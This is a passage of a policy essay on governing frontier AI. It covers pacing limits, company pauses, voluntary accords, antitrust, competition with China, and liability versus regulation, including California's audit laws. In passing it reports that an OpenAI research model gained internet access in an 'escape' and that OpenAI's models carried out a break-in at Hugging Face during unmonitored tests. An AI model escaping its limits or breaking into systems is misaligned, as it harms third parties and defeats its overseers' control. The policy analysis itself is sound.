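Blocking a model only when it becomes dangerous is a conditional form of pacing. IFP, an American think tank, proposes something similar, in which companies would have to be given reasons to move resources out of automated AI research, but only if that research crossed a risk threshold. A conditional rule imposes little burden if the danger never arrives. But each time a company approaches the threshold, someone has to decide whether the company has crossed it, and billions of dollars of the company's money depend on the decision. A waiting period requires a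 similar judgement about which models are "significantly" more capable, but not about how dangerous they are.

Anthropic has begun a weaker version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though it may still use it for safety and security work. The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists other steps, including pausing the general release of new frontier models and moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

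In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate how much delay such measures would cause. Dean and Larsen made a similar estimate for a cap on capability research.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 15% cap on computing power for capability research, from January 2027 | About a year until AI improves itself explosively |
| 60 to 90 days' wait | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research; 3.5 to 5 months until it automates nearly all office work |
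| 14 days' wait | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| One six-week delay in training | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |

These figures are medians of wide ranges, and they come from a group that wants a longer slowdown. The six-week delay has so little effect because the company's other research continues during it. This small effect is a weak criticism of Anthropic, which says it mainly wanted the time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment. Moving 100 people out of capability research may also slow the company down in a way the forecast doesn't account for.

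Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that there might be six more generations of models between the start of runaway self-improvement and dangerous AI. Waiting 14 days for each generation would give at most 12 weeks, which isn't much time to solve problems that researchers have worked on for years.

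Competition probably explains why Anthropic chose 14 days even though Amodei recommends at least 60. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law would require Anthropic's rivals to wait too.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI also says it supports pacing. Sam Altman wrote in September that pacing does not mean stopping (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). Altman said that companies' older safety policies focused on finished models and neglected what happens during development. OpenAI now writes a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that an activity is safe enough, before any training run that it expects to increase capability significantly. Altman would welcome a federal law but does not think companies need to wait for one.

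OpenAI is known to have paused training twice in 2026, both times in response to safety problems. On 18 August, after the Hugging Face break-in, it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, Axios reported. It then stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains frontier models without live internet access, and staff can halt a model's output within 35 seconds.

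The pauses show that a leading developer can stop for a week or two and remain a leading developer. They are weaker evidence that a company would slow down before something went wrong. The second pause began less than a week after Altman's post, so writing safety cases had not yet prevented another escape.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that a steadier pace might lose little time overall. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. This is a good argument for precautions that prevent such setbacks, but not for a slowdown of a year or more, which would cause a far longer delay than the setbacks have.

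### Promises without penalties

President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, which mainly concern how they supervise their models, not how fast they develop them. The accord names no penalty for breaking these promises, and it creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. The White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

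David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, argued that companies can slow down without a new law and that product liability is enough to make them careful. Any company acting alone can slow down without a new law. But it is doubtful that product liability is enough for disasters too large for a developer to pay for, and it may not cover internal tests at all. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says he wants to keep existing liability but rejects the idea that it can ensure safety by itself.

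Critics object to letting companies set their own pace. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord as telling companies to press ahead and "police yourselves". A company can also withdraw from a voluntary arrangement just when it becomes expensive. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's post pointed out that METR needs Anthropic's consent for access to the company, while banks cannot refuse their examiners.

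Voluntary promises can have some legal force. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on the company's public statements about safety, and a company that lied about its pace of development could face a similar claim. Dean and Larsen suggest that developers include their computing reports in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, so that a false report could bring a fine. These fines are small, so Dean and Larsen want to move the reports into financial disclosures or a stronger law as soon as possible.

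Voluntary steps also show other companies and lawmakers what is practical. Amodei says that when recruits tell rival companies they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, the rivals often become interested in it. This may work for practices that attract staff, but a long delay could put off ambitious researchers if they prefer a company that is moving faster.

### Who may set the pace?

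American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, because such agreements usually raise prices. One developer can legally slow down on its own, and others can follow. But if they agree on a release date or a limit on training, they risk criminal charges and lawsuits for three times the damage. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a waiver that would let companies coordinate a slowdown, while Altman does not want to wait for one.

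An agreement between developers to limit the pace of AI development may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional rule that stopped engineers from competing on price, although the engineers argued that competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Joint technical standards for testing or monitoring would be easier to defend than a joint limit on pace, because courts often weigh the benefits of such standards against the harm to competition.

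This suspicion is reasonable. In 1969 the US government accused the large American carmakers of agreeing to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case. An agreement to move slowly had protected the companies and harmed the public. AI developers could likewise use talks about safety to delay cheaper products or keep out new competitors.

A waiver would help only if the companies wanted more caution. Suppose the invented developer and its rival each expect to bear 60% of the harm they cause. The safety measure would save each company $240 million and cost it $200 million, but a developer that took the measure alone would also lose $300 million in sales. Neither would therefore take it alone, but both would agree to take it together. If they expected to bear only 30% of the harm, the measure would save each company $120 million, which is less than it costs, so they would not agree to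 it even with a waiver.

A pace set by law would avoid both difficulties, since companies that obey a law aren't making an agreement and can't refuse to take part. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could impose one with almost no preparation. One of their readers replied that no existing law mentions limits on training or computing power. The president might try emergency powers, but in a recent case about tariffs the Supreme Court read one of the main emergency laws narrowly. New regulations often take one to two years to write. The government can act much faster, as it did with the June order that took two of Anthropic's models offline, but that order used export controls and lasted less than three weeks. A lasting limit would probably require Congress to pass a law.

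### Would China overtake the United States?

The strongest objection to pacing is that foreign competitors would not slow down. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If a 15% cap delayed American progress by a year while Chinese companies continued at full speed, it could erase that lead. If unsafe AI then came from China, Americans would have given up their advantage without avoiding the danger.

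Chinese companies might slow down too, however, because part of their progress comes from American models. They can train their own models on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation, or steal the models. Lifland and colleagues argue that if American companies had less capable models, there would be less to copy. A slower pace would also give American companies time to better protect their models from theft. But copying mostly helps companies that are behind, so slower American progress would hold Chinese companies back less once they had caught up.

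Parrack thinks that the lead in computing power matters more than the lead in months. By his estimate, the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. That might make its research 1.9 times as fast, because doubling the number of chips does not double the speed of research. These two numbers fit a rule in which

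$$\text{research speed} \propto (\text{computing power})^{0.51}.$$

This rule gives a rough estimate of how much a cap would slow research. Suppose both companies use 64% of their computing power for capability research, and a law cuts the American company's share to 20%. Its research would slow to a little over half its former speed, which is still about 5% faster than the Chinese company's. With a 15% cap, its research would be about 10% slower than the Chinese company's. The American company would roughly keep its lead in both cases, at least for a while, if the rule holds for such large cuts and the Chinese company gets no more chips.

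That last condition is why supporters of pacing usually want strict export controls as well. Amodei supports the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, three bills that would tighten American controls on chip technology. If controls failed because of smuggling, or because China learned to make better chips, a slowdown would become riskier every year. Parrack also considers a scenario in which China combines its companies' computing power and the United States does not, which would shrink any single American company's advantage.

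Even if export controls work, they may not provide enough time for safety research. Lifland believes that making the risk from AI very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research now, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume as slowly as possible if negotiations failed. Amodei rejects a pause because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. Their disagreement depends largely on how long safety research will take, which nobody knows.

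Talks with China have at least started. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline requires much less trust than a joint limit on the pace of development, which would require each country to check the other's data centres. Anthropic asked in June for a slowdown that others could verify, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Audits of American companies could help develop verification methods, but they would not give American inspectors access to China.

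### When virus research paused

Biologists have paused dangerous research before. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers agreed to stop experiments that could make the H5N1 bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days but did not resume for a year. They managed this without a law, but they were a small group who knew each other, and none of them stood to lose billions of dollars.

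The US government went further in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at its own laboratories. It stopped funding gain-of-function research that seemed likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause halted 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later exempted 10 of them, some because they were useful for public health. The government could enforce the pause by withholding money. It could only ask privately funded laboratories to join in, and most frontier AI developers are also privately funded.

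Definitions caused trouble here too. In 2016 the NIH decided that the pause did not cover experiments in which the research group EcoHealth Alliance combined parts of different bat coronaviruses, but the group had to stop and report if any of the new viruses grew more than ten times as well as the original. The NIH later accused EcoHealth of failing to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth denied.

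The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for proposals that might create a dangerous pandemic virus. It later approved new funding for two laboratories whose bird flu experiments had started the debate. The pause therefore changed how officials decided on such research more than which research they would fund, and nobody knows whether it prevented an accident. Officials took three years to write the new rules, while Dean and Larsen expect their cap on AI research to gain about one year.

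## How do the tools work together?

OpenAI already faces several of these tools at once. Since the July break-in, a public interest law group and the state of California have sued the company, and the European Commission has demanded information that could lead to a fine. One tool can make up for the weaknesses of another, but combining them can also make a developer pay twice for the same harm or excuse it for harm it should have prevented.

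### Shavell's four questions

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) sets out four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation. Liability has the advantage if companies understand a risk better than the government does, because they can choose precautions that suit their own case. Regulation has the advantage if companies couldn't pay for the harm they might cause, or if victims probably wouldn't sue them. Liability also tends to cost less to run, because courts deal only with accidents that have happened, while a regulator also has to inspect companies that would never have caused one.

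The answers vary a lot between different kinds of AI harm:

| | Bad advice to one user | Break-in by an AI agent | Mass-casualty attack aided by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The developer | The developer, if it looks | Developer and government each know part |
| Could the developer pay? | Yes | Usually | No |
| Would victims sue and win? | Often, if the loss is large | Only if they can trace the attack | Doubtful |
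| Which system costs less to run? | Liability | Regulation, for simple rules | Regulation |
| Better tool | Mostly liability | Both | Mostly regulation |

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells someone that two medicines are safe to take together, and the person ends up in hospital. Liability suits this case because no regulator could write a rule for every such answer, but the developer can test its model, and the saved conversation shows who gave the advice. Liability works less well for small losses because many people may not claim. If 10,000 people lost $500 each and one in 50 claimed, the developer would pay $100,000 for $5 million of harm.

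In the July break-in, OpenAI knew more about its tests than any regulator did, though it took days to notice what its models had done. It could have paid the $100 million or so that Hugging Face asked for, but an attack on hospitals might cost more than a developer has. Hugging Face learned who was responsible only because OpenAI told it, and then chose not to sue. A rule that monitoring must stay on during tests would be easy to check, and liability could cover dangers that nobody thought to write a rule about.

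Government scientists may know more about which pathogens would be dangerous in a mass-casualty attack, while the developer knows more about what its model can do. No developer could pay the damages for a million deaths, and courts might refuse to hold a developer liable for what a terrorist did with its model. There are only about five frontier developers, so inspecting all of them is affordable.

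Shavell concluded that the law already broadly follows this pattern, using lawsuits for ordinary accidents and direct rules for serious hazards to health or the environment. Frontier AI doesn't fit either category, because one model can cause all three harms.

### Using both

Regulation and liability can also make up for each other's mistakes, as Shavell (1983) showed in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. In the model, companies differ in the harm $h$ that they could cause. Each company knows its own $h$, but the regulator knows only how $h$ varies across companies. Spending $x$ on care leaves a probability $p(x)$ of an accident, so society wants each company to minimise

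$$x + p(x)\,h.$$

Under liability, a company instead minimises

$$x + p(x)\,q\,\min(h,y),$$

where $q$ is the chance that victims sue and $y$ is the most the company can pay. It takes too little care if victims sometimes don't sue or if the harm is larger than it can pay for. A regulator has a different problem. It can't tell the companies apart, so it has to set one standard, which is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the dangerous ones.

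Suppose nine of ten AI models could each cause $100 million of harm and the tenth could cause $8.1 billion. Spending $x$ million dollars on care leaves a $1/x$ chance of an accident. The developers could pay for all the harm, but victims sue only one time in four.

| | Care for each safer model | Care for the dangerous model | Total cost of care and expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | $10 million | $90 million | $360 million |
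| Regulation alone | $30 million | $30 million | $600 million |
| Liability alone | $5 million | $45 million | $450 million |
| Both | $10 million | $45 million | $405 million |

When developers face both a spending standard and liability, the regulator can lower the standard from $30 million to $10 million, the right amount for the safer models. The threat of lawsuits still makes the dangerous model's developer spend more than that.

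Liability adds nothing if it is too weak. If victims sued only one time in 25, the threat of lawsuits would lead the dangerous model's developer to spend $18 million, so the best policy would be the $30 million standard for everyone. At the other extreme, if every company always paid for all the harm it caused, liability alone would be best.

These results ignore the cost of running courts and agencies, and assume that companies understand their own risks. Shavell relaxes the second assumption in an extension where the regulator knows something about the danger that companies don't. A standard can then also correct for companies that underestimate the danger.

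### Centrepiece or gap-filler?

Van der Merwe and colleagues think that tort law, which lets victims sue for damages, should fill the gaps around regulation. If they had to choose one, they would probably choose regulation. But they would keep lawsuits even with a strong regulator, because courts can judge an accident on its facts when the rules are out of date, and because companies may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency.

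Weil would make liability the main tool and use others to fill its gaps. He argues that if a safety rule is clearly worth following, a developer that expects to pay for harm will probably follow it without being told to. When a rule's value is less clear, the regulator has to guess both the risk and the cost of compliance, so some rules will be too strict and others too lax. Weil therefore expects regulation to hold back innovation at least as much as liability would for the same reduction in risk.

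The July break-in is some evidence against relying on current liability law. Negligence law already applied to OpenAI, and the company still ran its tests without monitoring. But Weil defends a much stronger system, with strict liability, punitive damages for near misses and compulsory insurance.

Much of the disagreement is about whether such a system is possible. Van der Merwe and colleagues say damages can't deter a company from causing harm larger than its wealth. Weil thinks punitive damages can, but only if courts or legislatures change the rules for awarding them and if near misses usually come before catastrophes.

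The two sides also differ on how much a regulator could achieve. Weil doubts that any rules short of a ban on models above some level of capability could guarantee safety. Van der Merwe and colleagues point to precautions that developers can already take, such as testing for dangerous capabilities. Both can be right, since rules can be worth having even if they don't eliminate the risk.

Another difference is how far to trust companies to judge their own risks. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry about something like the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins the auction. If five developers had equally dangerous models, the one that most underestimated the danger would be the keenest to release its model. Liability wouldn't stop that developer, because it wouldn't expect to pay damages. Weil's answer is compulsory insurance, which he admits is a bit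 of a hybrid between liability and regulation. The insurer would do much of what a licensing agency does.

Weil accepts that liability has other limits. Developers could move to countries with weaker liability, and liability would matter less if a government took over AI development. A company may also be unable to protect its models from a foreign state's hackers, however large its liability, so he sees a case for security rules and direct government help.

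Each side defends laws that the United States mostly doesn't have. For the largest harms, van der Merwe and colleagues seem to have the better argument, because a required precaution works even if no near miss ever reaches a court. Weil's argument is stronger for the many smaller harms that no agency could list in advance.

### Protection for following the rules

American courts usually treat a developer's compliance with the relevant regulations as evidence of reasonable care, but victims can still argue that the developer should have done more. Lawmakers can change this by making compliance a full defence. They can also create a safe harbour, which protects a developer that meets a stated standard, even a voluntary one.

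In American medicine, federal approval of a product shields its maker from some lawsuits but not others. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that patients generally can't use state law to challenge the safety of a medical device that passed the FDA's full approval process. A year later, it let a patient sue a drug company over an inadequate warning, even though the FDA had approved the label.

A safe harbour can make developers more careful. Suppose the invented developer is strictly liable but expects to pay for only 45% of any harm, because some victims will never trace the harm to it. The $200 million safety measure would save it only $180 million in damages, so it skips the measure. Suppose instead that the law protects any developer that takes the measure from all damages. The measure would then save the developer $225 million, so the developer buys it. Expected harm falls from $500 million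 to $100 million. Victims can no longer collect damages, but they are better off because they bear $100 million of harm instead of $275 million.

The same safe harbour can also remove a developer's reason to do more. Suppose a further precaution costing $30 million would cut the remaining chance of disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%, preventing $50 million of expected harm. A strictly liable developer that expected to pay for all the harm would take it. With a safe harbour, the developer owes nothing once it has taken the original measure, so it skips the further one.

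Whether the safe harbour helps therefore depends on how much of the harm the developer expects to bear:

| Share of harm the developer bears | Without a safe harbour | With a safe harbour | Change in society's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | No precautions | No precautions | None |
| 40% to 50% | No precautions | The measure | +$200 million |
| 50% to 60% | The measure | The measure | None |
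| Above 60% | The measure and the further precaution | The measure | −$20 million |

The possible gain here is much larger than the possible loss, but the loss would grow if researchers kept finding better precautions while the standard stayed the same. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that this kind of protection could freeze safety practices while the field is still young. They more firmly oppose unconditional protection such as Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

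Lawmakers could instead halve the damages for developers that meet the standard. For the developer that bears 45% of the harm, the measure would save $202.5 million, just enough to cover its cost. A developer that would otherwise bear all the harm would keep half of its incentive to do more, so it would take the further precaution if it cost less than $25 million.

### California's audit laws

An early version of California's SB 813 offered developers some protection from lawsuits. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private organisations chosen by the state's attorney general would have certified AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. This presumption might have helped developers less than it seems, because victims who sue for negligence already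 have to prove carelessness, though a jury might have found an official certificate persuasive.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker bill, without the presumption, on 9 September 2026. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a developer's having had an audit that followed an official standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. That is close to how courts already treat compliance with regulations. The law doesn't make anyone liable just for failing to meet a standard, nor does it require developers to hire an assessor. Seven state senators voted against an earlier version, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), but none voted against the final one.

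The law does create an official status for auditors. By January 2028, a state agency has to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations", based partly on their expertise and independence. The agency also has to set out how it would decide whether to suspend or end this status, for example after an auditor misrepresents its findings.

A careful developer might pay for a voluntary audit to reduce the risk that a court mistakenly finds it negligent. Suppose the hypothetical developer has taken the measure, leaving $100 million of expected harm, and expects a court to find it negligent by mistake one time in five. Its expected damages are $20 million, so an audit that halved the chance of a mistake would reduce them by $10 million. A developer that had skipped the measure would have less reason to invite an auditor, since a critical report could help victims in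 court. Voluntary audits may therefore attract the developers that need them least, unless insurers or customers start to insist on them.

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. It regulates the auditors and doesn't protect developers from liability either (text in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of whether an AI system's controls comply with state law. They can't audit their own work or a company in which they have a financial interest, and they must report anything within the audit's scope that they couldn't examine. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law only bars people from seeking or accepting such a job while working on the audit.

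Under both laws, developers can choose and pay their own auditors. SB 813 bans officially recognised assessors from accepting payments that depend on the result, but an assessor that hopes for more work still has a reason to be lenient. Neither law requires the random assignment and central funding that helped make auditors more honest in the Gujarat pollution experiment.

### Paying twice

Taxes and damages can add up to more than the harm. Suppose a model would earn its developer $350 million, needs a $200 million safety measure, and would still cause $100 million of expected harm. Society would gain $50 million from its release. But if the developer paid a $100 million risk tax and was also strictly liable for the full harm, it would expect to lose $50 million and wouldn't release the model.

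The government could avoid this by taxing only the harm the developer would never have to pay for. If the developer could pay at most $10 billion after a disaster, it would expect to pay $20 million in damages with the measure and $100 million without it. A tax of $80 million with the measure and $400 million without it would bring the totals to $100 million and $500 million, the same as the expected harm.

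Combining fines with damages is less of a problem, because a careful developer can avoid the fine. Van der Merwe and colleagues think the combination is most useful when a regulator would struggle to detect violations. With a 25% chance of detection, a fine alone had to exceed $800 million to make the invented developer take the measure. If the developer could also lose $10 billion in damages, the measure would save it $80 million in expected damages, and skipping the measure would gain it only $120 million. A fine of just over $480 million would then be enough.

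Heavy combined penalties become a problem if courts and regulators make mistakes, because careful developers then face them too. A court and a regulator might also disagree about what care requires, which would leave a developer unsure how to satisfy both.

### Federal law or state law?

Congress can override state laws, a power called preemption. It could override only laws written for AI, such as SB 53, or it could also block claims under older state laws, including the negligence rules that victims rely on and the laws California is using against OpenAI. If Congress blocked all of these without setting a federal standard to replace them, it would protect developers no matter how careless they were.

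Supporters of a single national law point out that developers sell the same models everywhere, so the strictest state can end up setting the rules for the whole country. Preparing different reports for different states also costs money without making a model safer. But states can act when Congress doesn't. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so", according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Newsom has joined major AI companies in asking Congress for national standards, but MLex (2026) expects other states to follow California's example next year.

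Opponents of state AI laws have tried to block them through Congress and the courts. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law is invalid. The bipartisan Senate draft of September 2026 would have overridden state AI laws in return for a federal power to block unsafe models, which is better for safety than a moratorium that replaces state laws with nothing. Talks on the draft had stalled by the end of that month.

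Unless Congress passes such a law or a court intervenes, state laws continue to apply, and the states are still using them. California sued OpenAI in November, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.
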